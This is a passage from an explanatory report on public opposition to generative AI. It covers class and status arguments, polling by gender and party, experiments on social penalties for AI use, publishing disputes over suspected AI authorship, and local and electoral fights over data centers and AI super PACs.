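Some defenders of AI think the class argument has the sides reversed. They see the opposition as coming largely from educated professionals who are protecting their status against people who can now do similar work without the same training. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, makes this case in *AI Could Have Written This* (2025), which describes the phrase in its title as a classist slur.

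Sarkar writes about "AI shaming", which means treating someone's use of AI as a personal failing. Professionals have long gained status from writing fluent reports and emails, a skill that usually takes years of education. Chatbots now give anyone much of that fluency. Sarkar argues that this makes middle-class professionals anxious, and that they respond by mocking AI-assisted writing to keep outsiders out, which sociologists call boundary work.

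Some evidence supports the view that the conflict over AI is a class conflict. Wealthy people have always hired speechwriters and editors, usually without much embarrassment. Amateurs who search books for signs of machine writing have disproportionately harmed nonwhite authors. Someone who learned English as an adult may depend on a chatbot to sound professional, and a colleague who sneers at the result is mocking a disadvantage.

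Readers can object to AI-assisted writing without being snobs. An email that took ten seconds to generate may take ten minutes to read, and fluent prose can hide unchecked claims. Readers also make these complaints about executives and professors, who already have professional status. Sarkar works for a company that sells AI writing tools, which is a reason to examine the argument about snobbery carefully but not to reject it. Researchers could separate snobbery from other motives by showing people identical AI-assisted texts and varying only what they learn about the author's background. If readers judged the same paragraph more harshly when they thought a cleaner wrote it than when they thought a lawyer did, that would strongly support Sarkar's argument.

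The status argument is also less persuasive when applied to the whole backlash. Many of the illustrators who protested on ArtStation were skilled but had little money, and losing commissions would lower their income as well as their prestige. Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and they can't all belong to a threatened professional elite.

### Does class predict opinion?

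Income and education affect some opinions of AI but not others. In May 2026 YouGov found that lower-income Americans were more worried about AI's effect on jobs. This makes sense even if AI threatens rich and poor equally, because people with few savings suffer more from losing a job. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that college graduates used AI heavily and also worried about it. Graduates often do office work that chatbots are good at, so they may worry because they have seen what the software can do.

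Answers to ABC's question about inequality varied little by income, but Democrats and Republicans were 30 points apart. Party therefore seems to predict belief in this part of the class argument much better than income does.

Occupation also makes the conflict harder to divide by class. Factory robots mainly threatened manual workers, whereas generative AI can do many of the tasks of analysts, designers and programmers. These employees depend on their wages, so a class framing counts them as workers, but many earn far more than the electricians and nurses whose jobs seem safer. Some also own shares in the companies that employ them, so an engineer at an AI company can be both an owner and a replaceable worker.

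If the class conflict were mainly about self-interest, people who felt threatened by AI should be the ones who want the government to protect workers. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a British experiment from July 2023 that tested this idea. The 1,041 participants, all working-age adults with ChatGPT accounts, improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about jobs, AI and government policy.

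Using ChatGPT made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or want the government to limit it. It did not make them more afraid of losing their own jobs, but it did increase their support for government-funded training and lead them to place themselves further to the left. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose slightly, although this result was only marginally significant.

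Haslberger and colleagues conclude that people were responding to sociotropic concerns, which are about society rather than their own situation. Participants may have thought that AI would help them but harm others, or that it would create enough wealth to compensate those who lost out. The experiment did not measure these motives directly. The move to the left is also less convincing than it sounds, because participants described their politics after answering the policy questions and may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

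Among participants without a degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT expected to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%, a difference small enough to be chance. This is a problem for the claim that cheap AI tools mainly help people without credentials. Even if chatbots improve their work, these people may expect better-educated colleagues to benefit more.

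Using ChatGPT brought the two education groups closer together on social policy. Among people who didn't use it, graduates were more supportive of government help with jobs, training and unemployment, but among those who did, the difference almost disappeared. Haslberger and colleagues consider this finding only suggestive until someone repeats it with a larger sample. The experiment also took place when chatbots were much weaker, and people who saw a current model do their work might be more alarmed.

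The survey experiment in Germany, Italy and the United States also suggests that people worry about AI on behalf of others. Among those who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected an increase. Battiston and colleagues found that reading a pessimistic statement made participants 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their views, but did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to lose their own jobs. Participants could have accepted the statement as a description of the economy without applying it to themselves.

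The participants' policy preferences did not follow the class argument closely. Reading any of the three statements slightly increased support for redistribution. Even the optimistic statement, which predicted higher productivity and new jobs, had this effect, so the increase can't be due to a belief that workers would lose. Near the end of the survey, participants could follow a link and sign a real petition. About 3% did, and most of these unusually motivated people did not want simply to resist AI. Among them, 52% chose the balanced petition, which supported both promoting AI and protecting workers, 36% chose the pessimistic one, and 12% chose the optimistic one.

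Personal risk still matters in some circumstances. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a chatbot performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for traditional redistribution. Seeing a machine do one's own job may therefore affect opinion more than hearing a politician talk about the economy. In the three-country experiment, the statements reduced polarization overall but increased it among people in jobs with high exposure to AI and people not in work, education or training.

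Class framing describes why people object to AI more accurately than it describes who objects. Job losses and the concentration of wealth are among the most common complaints, but people at every income level make them, often without expecting to lose their own jobs. A politician who uses the class argument can appeal to far more people than AI currently threatens, but cannot assume that those with the most to lose will be the most receptive.

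## How has AI divided people along cultural lines?

People with the same politics and similar incomes can disagree about whether it is acceptable to use generative AI at all, and their views depend a lot on the group they belong to. Most engineers at a large software company use it openly, while an illustrator who admits to using it may lose customers. Women are also more negative about AI than men, and in one recent poll that gap was as wide as the one between conservatives and liberals.

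Social pressure can discourage people from using AI or from criticizing it. In the survey behind *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some people said they would be ashamed to admit using AI tools, while others worked for companies that encouraged their use. One lecturer would not tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they "are in love with AI" and would not listen to criticism.

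### Women and men

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, both for them personally and for society. The table gives the percentages from Pew's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). The remaining respondents expected an equal mix, were not sure or did not answer.

| Expected impact | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for them personally | 29 | 17 |
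| Negative for them personally | 27 | 33 |
| Positive for society | 22 | 11 |
| Negative for society | 36 | 43 |

Women were more pessimistic than men about AI and, by a wider margin, less likely to be hopeful. When asked about its impact on them personally, women were 12 points less likely than men to give the positive answer and six points more likely to give the negative one.

Morgan Stanley found a wider gender gap when it asked 2,000 consumers in late September for their overall view of AI. Positive views led by 30 points among men, while negative views led by one point among women, according to *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026). Conservatives and liberals were also 31 points apart. Women are more liberal on average, but that can't explain much of the gender gap. Even if the share of liberals were 15 points higher among women than among men, and the share of conservatives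 15 points lower, ideology would account for less than five of the 31 points.

Lack of experience with chatbots doesn't explain women's more negative views well either. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to have used one. By 2026 that gap had almost closed, with 50% of men and 47% of women having used one, but women were still more negative. Men do use chatbots more often, and 35% of them say chatbots help their productivity, compared with 25% of women.

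Women may be getting less out of AI at work. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), based partly on a survey of more than 5,000 adults, found that employed women were less likely than employed men to report training, mentorship or encouragement to use AI. Workers of both sexes who had this support saw more value in AI, though people who already like AI may also seek out training. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) found that men's employment has grown faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI. These differences in what people gain from AI have little to do with culture.

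### What artists and writers want to protect

Artists are probably the professional group most hostile to AI. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it at all. Luccioni and LaCroix think this hostility comes partly from contradictory pressures, since artists may need AI to keep corporate clients but must avoid it to keep their reputation with everyone else.

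Consent and payment are the easiest of the artists' demands to define. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate sites to train its models, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore compensates authors for piracy but does not change whether companies need consent to train on their work. It also pays nothing to illustrators whose pictures were copied from public websites.

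A model trained only on licensed work would satisfy the demand for consent, but many artists and their customers would still object to it. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) studies an online community where people commission pictures of fictional characters, often as birthday presents or for social media profiles. These customers know about AI tools but continue to pay human artists because they value the work and care that go into a picture and enjoy discussing it with the artist. For them, a generated picture is a poor substitute even if it looks just as good.

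The community expects artists to oppose AI publicly, but its members disagree about what counts as using it. They argue about whether an artist may generate ideas with AI, trace a generated image, copy a pose from one or paint with automated brushes. Most consider whether human skill and judgment remain central, but that standard is loose enough to make accusations easy.

Complaints about slop are different, because they concern the whole environment in which people read and look at things. The journalist Jason Koebler finds AI writing mentally exhausting to filter out, and thinks it is starting to distort how humans write. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Koebler describes a "Zombie Internet" where bots talk to people, people use AI to talk to other people, and readers may give heartfelt advice to an account that a marketing firm runs. Readers can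 object to this deception even if they don't care how hard anyone worked.

### Accusations of AI use

The most prominent dispute in publishing began with a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, which Mia Ballard published independently in February 2025. Early reviews were good, and Hachette, one of the largest publishers, planned an American edition for May 2026. But many readers accused Ballard of using AI, and in March 2026, a day after *The New York Times* showed Hachette evidence that the text was AI-generated, the company canceled the book, according to The Washington Times (2026). The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports that Hachette also stopped selling the British edition, because it had investigated the text and concluded that AI generated large portions of it.

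Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, estimated that AI had generated 78% of the book. Ballard denies using AI to write it and blames an editor who worked on the self-published version, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's summary of a WIRED report. A publishing commentator quoted in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) complained that Hachette had given Ballard no chance to defend herself in public.

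The next big case involved Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas who had sold a first crime novel and a second book for a reported $2.4 million after 14 publishers bid. In late July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript, saying they could no longer substantiate his earlier answers to their questions about AI. Nobody established that AI had written any of it. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), Falade offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages as proof that the book was his. Publishers have a commercial reason to be strict, because American copyright law does not protect machine-written text without enough human authorship.

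Suspicions of AI use can also become mixed up with other accusations, such as plagiarism. When critics claimed in September that AI had written the prize-winning novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, his publishers defended him. In October Orélien denied using AI but admitted "mistakes" involving plagiarism (Rivet, 2026, *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'*). The book dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, and Orélien stopped trying to prove that he had written it unaided. His German publisher then canceled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use (Entangled Text, 2026, *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel*).

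The artist Ben Moran is a clearer example of someone wrongly accused of using AI. In December 2022 Moran posted a digital painting, made for a book cover, on Reddit's main art forum, which prohibited AI art to protect human artists. A moderator banned Moran for breaking this rule. Moran offered to share the working file, whose layers would show how the picture had been painted, but the moderator refused to lift the ban and advised Moran to find a different style, saying nobody would believe that work in this one was human. Other users protested so strongly that the moderators temporarily closed the forum to the public.

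People are generally bad at telling AI writing from human writing. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites experiments in which readers could not reliably distinguish AI-generated personal profiles from human ones and relied on misleading intuitions. Software may do better, but even a good detector wrongly flags many people's work if most of the work it checks is human. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 20. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 18 AI manuscripts and about ten human ones, so more than a third of the accused authors will be innocent.

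Writers and artists suspected of using AI also cannot easily clear themselves. Several companies sell software that records a writer's keystrokes and drafts, but Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that a cheat could type out AI-generated text by hand. The art-commission community described in *But Can You Draw It Live?* has developed a procedure called a duidu, in which a suspected artist draws live. This is hard to fake, but passing does not prove that the artist drew the disputed picture. An honest artist who works slowly or gets nervous in front of an audience might also fail.

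### How people judge those who use AI

Experiments confirm that people often think less of someone who uses AI, even when the work is identical. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, four preregistered studies with more than 4,400 participants in total. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes them in detail.

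In one study, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone they had used it. When 1,215 other people read descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, they did rate the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

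The researchers then asked 1,718 people to act as managers and hire someone for a task, with pay that depended on the worker's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to avoid candidates who used it daily, while frequent users tended to prefer them. In the last study, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalized emails. The penalty for using AI disappeared for the digital task, where AI was obviously useful, and participants considered AI users slightly more suitable.

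All the participants were judging strangers. Reif suggests the penalty may be weaker for a colleague already known for hard work.

Admitting to AI use also makes people less trusted. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% when the advertiser disclosed that AI had helped make an advertisement. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use, according to *AI transparency with customers*, a blog post by the chatbot vendor Datbot. The loss of trust was about as persistent whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. It was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

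Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. Whether this makes disclosure worthwhile depends on the chance of getting caught, and most clients cannot recognize AI work. If a designer would lose 20 points of a client's trust by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers have a particular incentive to hide AI use because they depend on public reviews. The author Coral Hart, who has produced 370 novels with AI since 2025, openly advises other writers not to disclose it, although Amazon requires authors to report it when they publish through its Kindle service.

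People who hide their use of AI also harm those who don't use it, because nobody can be sure who is telling the truth. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2025) asked participants to evaluate the work of mock freelance writers. Participants gave worse evaluations to writers they suspected of using AI and were less likely to recommend hiring them, whether or not the suspicion was correct.

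Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had workers count emojis in five pictures for a £1 bonus. Some workers had AI answers available. The researchers then gave 491 British adults 40 pence each to keep or spend on destroying the workers' bonuses, with each penny spent destroying five pence. These participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI for all five tasks. They also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, so AI use accounts for roughly 26 of the 36 percentage points.

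Workers who only said they had not used AI lost slightly more than workers who visibly had not used it (11.5% against 9.7%), which suggests some distrust of such claims. The task, counting emojis, had little purpose except to earn money through effort, so using AI may have looked more like cheating than it would in an office.

The penalty is much weaker in some settings. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed identical code to 1,026 engineers at a Chinese technology company. Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference by age or sex, but judging a real colleague's profession may bring out biases that a short description does not.

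In the Chinese study, the average rating fell by 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = −0.31), enough to move an engineer from the middle of the ranking to about the 38th percentile. Almost all of this penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (−0.46), while those who had adopted it imposed hardly any (−0.02). If familiarity with AI explains this difference, the penalty should disappear in a workplace where nearly everyone uses it.

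*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft, where 98% of the participants used AI to write code. Each of 447 engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels stating whether the author was junior or senior and whether AI had helped. The AI label had no detectable effect on judgments of competence (*d* = −0.07), and the result was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the Chinese one. However, the engineers rated the same code higher when the label said a senior engineer had written it.

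This failed replication comes from an important setting, but it has limits. The AI label was part of a short message that some engineers may not have read, and Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff are unusually accustomed to them. Other studies suggest the penalty depends on context. In two experiments with real money, *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* found that people mostly did not punish partners who disclosed using AI to write messages. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of research on journalism, found no uniform penalty for AI involvement.

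### "Software brain"

In his April 2026 essay *The People Do Not Yearn for Automation*, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, argues that people in the industry misunderstand everyone else because of "software brain". He describes this as the habit of seeing the world as a series of databases that structured language can control. To someone who thinks this way, Uber is a database of cars and riders, and a law is a command that society should execute.

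Patel accepts that this way of thinking works well in business, where companies control their own data and repeat the same processes. But AI is most useful to people who let it read their email, messages and calendars. The industry is therefore asking everyone to make their lives readable by software, which most people don't want to do. Apple, Google and Amazon have tried for more than a decade to interest the public in automated homes, with little success. Sam Altman has said that AI needs better marketing, but Patel replies that people already know the products from using them and that advertising can't change their reactions.

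Some technologists accept the diagnosis. *Software brain, AI backlash, databases, and automation*, by a builder of developer tools, calls it "uncomfortably precise". Dario Amodei also doubts that marketing would help, but he blames distrust of companies and governments, which began decades before AI. Unzyme Laboratories objects that people did not yearn for eyeglasses either, but they wanted to see and accepted glasses once they found that glasses worked. On this view, people who have no interest in automation may still want what it can do for them.

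The eyeglasses comparison is a fair objection to Patel's title but a weaker one to the essay, because glasses work without access to anyone's email. Most people use chatbots without connecting them to anything, which is a bigger problem for the essay. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users when Patel wrote, and they can ask it a question without turning their lives into a database. Some programmers also don't want more automation. Chad Whitacre, a longtime open-source developer, spent three long days building software with an AI tool, found the experience intoxicating and then disturbing, and left the industry.

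### The case for people who use AI

Defenders of AI stress that it helps disabled people, amateurs and people writing in a second language. Someone who cannot hold a brush can make a picture by describing it, and a dyslexic student can check an email before sending it. An amateur who uses AI to illustrate a story for friends would probably never have hired an artist, so no artist loses a commission. Defenders accuse critics of snobbery partly because shaming all AI users hurts these people too.

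National Novel Writing Month, an organization that challenged people to write a novel every November, said in 2024 that condemning AI outright had classist and ableist undertones. Several writers resigned from its boards, and some disabled writers were insulted by the suggestion that they needed AI to write. Disabled people disagree about AI as much as anyone, so their views can't settle the argument for either side. But those who find it useful have a strong claim to use it without apologizing.

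Defenders also point out that critics have scorned new artistic tools before. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire dismissed photography as a refuge for painters who lacked talent or were too lazy to finish their studies. Photography became an art anyway, and painting survived. The comparison is encouraging but selective, since people remember the scorned inventions that succeeded. Photography also put many miniature portrait painters out of work, and cameras, unlike generative AI, did not depend on copies of those artists' work.

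### Taste, morality or group identity?

Taste explains less of the dislike of AI work than complaints about ugly pictures and lifeless prose suggest, because labeling a work as AI-made can lower people's opinion of it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when the label attributed them to AI. Taste better explains complaints about slop, where low quality and quantity are part of the problem.

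The idea that group identity divides people over AI has more support. People who use AI are kinder to others who use it, and an art community that expects its members to denounce AI publicly is treating opposition as a condition of membership. However, group loyalty should make people hostile to AI users whatever the task, and Reif and colleagues found that the penalty for using AI disappeared for a task that suited it. Frequent users may also judge others less harshly because they know how much work remains after the chatbot has answered.

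Moral beliefs about effort, honesty and care best explain the evidence. In the emoji experiment, punishment increased with every additional task a worker gave to AI. People lose more trust in someone who is caught using AI than in someone who discloses it, as one would expect if they care about deception. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people criticized AI use much more for social tasks than for practical ones such as coding or scheduling, because using it for something personal suggested that the user cared less.

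The same moral beliefs can lead different groups to opposite rules about AI. Engineers mostly want code that works, so a colleague who uses AI to finish sooner hasn't cheated anyone. Someone who commissions a portrait as a birthday present is paying partly for the hours an artist spends on it, so an artist who secretly generates the picture has charged for work they didn't do. This explains the gender gap less well, since women seem to differ from men mainly in how much they expect to gain from AI.

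## How did data centers turn dislike of AI into an election issue?

Data centers gave people who dislike AI something they could vote against. In November 2026, voters in dozens of towns restricted data centers, and candidates across the country campaigned against them. Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections, but there is little evidence that data centers decided many of the races.

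A data center needs a site and usually a zoning change and several permits, whereas a company can release a chatbot without a town council's permission. Officials hold hearings where neighbors can object, and some officials have faced much worse, including a shooting at a councilman's home. Technology firms largely control how AI spreads, as Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) points out, but communities can use local permits and environmental rules to block a data center.

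People also object more when a data center would be close to them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, who split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally. But 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town, so at least a quarter of these voters oppose data centers locally but not nationally.

People who live near a data center put up with its drawbacks, while its benefits go to users everywhere. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard focus group participants describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some were unmoved to learn that data centers support GPS navigation and Netflix, because those services already worked and they saw no need for more buildings.

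### The local complaints

Noise and land use are the most noticeable problems. Cooling equipment runs day and night, and one proposed data center in Box Elder County, Utah, would cover about 40,000 acres. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February 2026. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

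Many states exempt data centers from sales tax to attract them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First projecting that the Texas exemption will cost $3.3 billion. An independent report put Ohio's lost revenue at more than $1 billion in a year, and the state's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, paused new tax breaks. These figures may overstate the loss, since some companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption and paid the state nothing.

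The dispute over jobs is mostly about how long they last. Construction employs many people for a few years, but the finished building needs few staff. Still, the public was hopeful at first. In a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, nearly two-thirds expected a local data center to create long-term jobs (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026).

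In the same survey, people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap shrank by about half after controlling for expected effects on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life predicted support nearly three times as strongly as any other expectation. However, people who already dislike the idea of a data center will probably also say that it would make life worse, so their answers about quality of life may partly reflect existing opposition.

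By the election, voters' most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills. In a late October survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% named higher bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. Opposition to data centers is therefore an imperfect measure of opposition to AI, since even people who use ChatGPT every day may not want to pay more for electricity.

### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

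A data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs, and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. Each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of those costs. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, the figure falls to 8 cents. If the utility must spend an extra $50 million a year to serve the data center, the figure rises to 12 cents. Greater demand can also raise the wholesale price of electricity, because grid operators must use more expensive power plants.

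Until 2024 the first effect seems to have been stronger. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. They think data centers reduced the average household's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024.

Simply comparing states would not show this, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. The planners could not have known today's electricity prices, so any link between their routes and recent prices might be due to data centers. But highways also attract factories and warehouses, which could also affect electricity prices, and the 1947 plan only weakly predicts where data centers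 are. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. The researchers warn that a shortage of new power plants could reverse the effect.

Residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's charitable arm. The review attributes the increases to a mix of regional causes. In California, the cost of wildfires adds about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Maine, repairs after the 2024 winter storms cost a typical customer of one utility about $20 a month. Data centers used only 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, so they are unlikely to have caused most of the national rise, but their share could reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028.

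The strongest reason to worry about data centers' effect on electricity bills is what may happen in the future. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if developers completed 371 announced Texas projects by 2030. In one representative case, residential electricity cost an extra 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices. Building new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Developers often announce projects they never build, so the real increase may be smaller.

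*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by E3, a consultancy that has worked for Amazon, notes that the reassuring national pattern does not hold in PJM, a grid that spans 13 states including Virginia. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) calls the evidence that data centers have raised household bills locally "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude". But utilities usually charge the same residential rates across their whole territory, so comparing households near a data center with those farther away could miss a cost that everyone shares.

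Voters who blame data centers for most of the recent increases in electricity bills are therefore probably wrong, but those who expect data centers to raise future bills have reasonable grounds, especially in Texas and the PJM region.

The fears about water are harder to justify nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly a tenth of 1% of what public water systems supply. The power plants that serve them consumed about 12 times as much. Data centers' water use can still be a serious problem for a dry county, but cooling systems that evaporate less water generally use more electricity.

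### Does environmental criticism change opinions of AI?

Criticism of AI's energy use can make people more negative about AI in general. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI could save energy, others read one about its heavy electricity use and emissions, and a control group read neither. The researchers also randomly varied whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist, which made almost no difference.

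Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group, which had read nothing, was slightly optimistic, averaging 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29.

The negative text also affected opinions unrelated to the environment. It lowered ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points and made people say they were less likely to use AI in the future. The positive text had neither effect. This is causal evidence that a complaint about electricity can worsen people's opinion of AI as a whole. However, the two texts were not exact opposites, because the positive one was mostly about energy efficiency in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general.

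The texts had smaller effects on support for policies. On another scale from −100 to 100, the control group's average support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was already 42. The negative text raised it by 5.4 points, while the positive text lowered it by 4.2, a change that could be due to chance. But the positive text raised support for a subsidy for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

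Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about data centers in participants' own towns, and they measured opinions immediately after people read the texts. A resident who has heard about a proposed site for months might not change their mind so easily.

### Opposition in both parties

Public opinion of data centers worsened within about a year. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found that 44% supported building them and 42% opposed it. By March 2026, 71% opposed one in their own area, according to a Gallup poll in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two polls can't show exactly how far opinion moved, because they asked different questions and people object more to local projects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has better evidence. It found that opposition to new local data centers rose 12 percentage points between early 2026 and the summer.

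Majorities of both parties opposed local data centers throughout 2026. The table gives the percentage who opposed one in their area, with party figures from Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*, Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) and Lundry.

| Survey | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71 | 75 | 63 | 12 |
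| University of Massachusetts, August | 65 | 76 | 52 | 24 |
| CBS News exit poll, November | 76 | 87 | 62 | 25 |

The party gap was twice as wide in November as in March, but the surveys came from different pollsters, and exit polls include only people who voted. If the gap did grow, Democrats probably became more hostile, since Republican opposition was almost the same in Gallup's poll and the exit poll. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Pluribus News that "data centers don't have a partisan friend".

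The local campaigns bring together conservative farmers, who want to protect their land and wells, and left-leaning environmentalists, who object to pollution and emissions. By late 2025 the campaigns had kept projects out of many communities in Virginia, Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania, including some that usually vote Republican, according to Fortune (2025). Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments against large data centers in ten cities and villages in 2026, and all ten passed. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions Black environmental organizers, who had opposed such projects for years.

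These groups can work together because they all want officials to refuse a permit, whatever their reasons. They might find it harder to agree on what to allow. In Zhou and colleagues' model, for example, new gas plants near data centers kept household bills down. A farmer worried about electricity prices might accept the plants, but an environmentalist probably wouldn't.

Some opponents want statewide moratoriums on data center construction. In June 2026 few politicians supported a pause or a ban, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Maine's Democratic governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium, but New York's one-year pause took effect in July. Seven local moratoriums and pauses passed in Maine in November, with an average of 74% of the vote, and the state's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

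A moratorium gives a state time to write rules about noise, water and who pays for new power lines, but it can send construction to another state. Brookings warns that if many places adopted moratoriums, the slowdown could damage AI companies' plans and a stock market that depends heavily on them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, opposes a national ban because some parts of the country want the investment.

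### The super PACs

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the elections mainly through super PACs, US political groups that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm supporting Democrats and another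 supporting Republicans.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result hardly shows that voters wanted less regulation. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much as the other. That doesn't show that Public First's money was useless, because he might have done worse without it.

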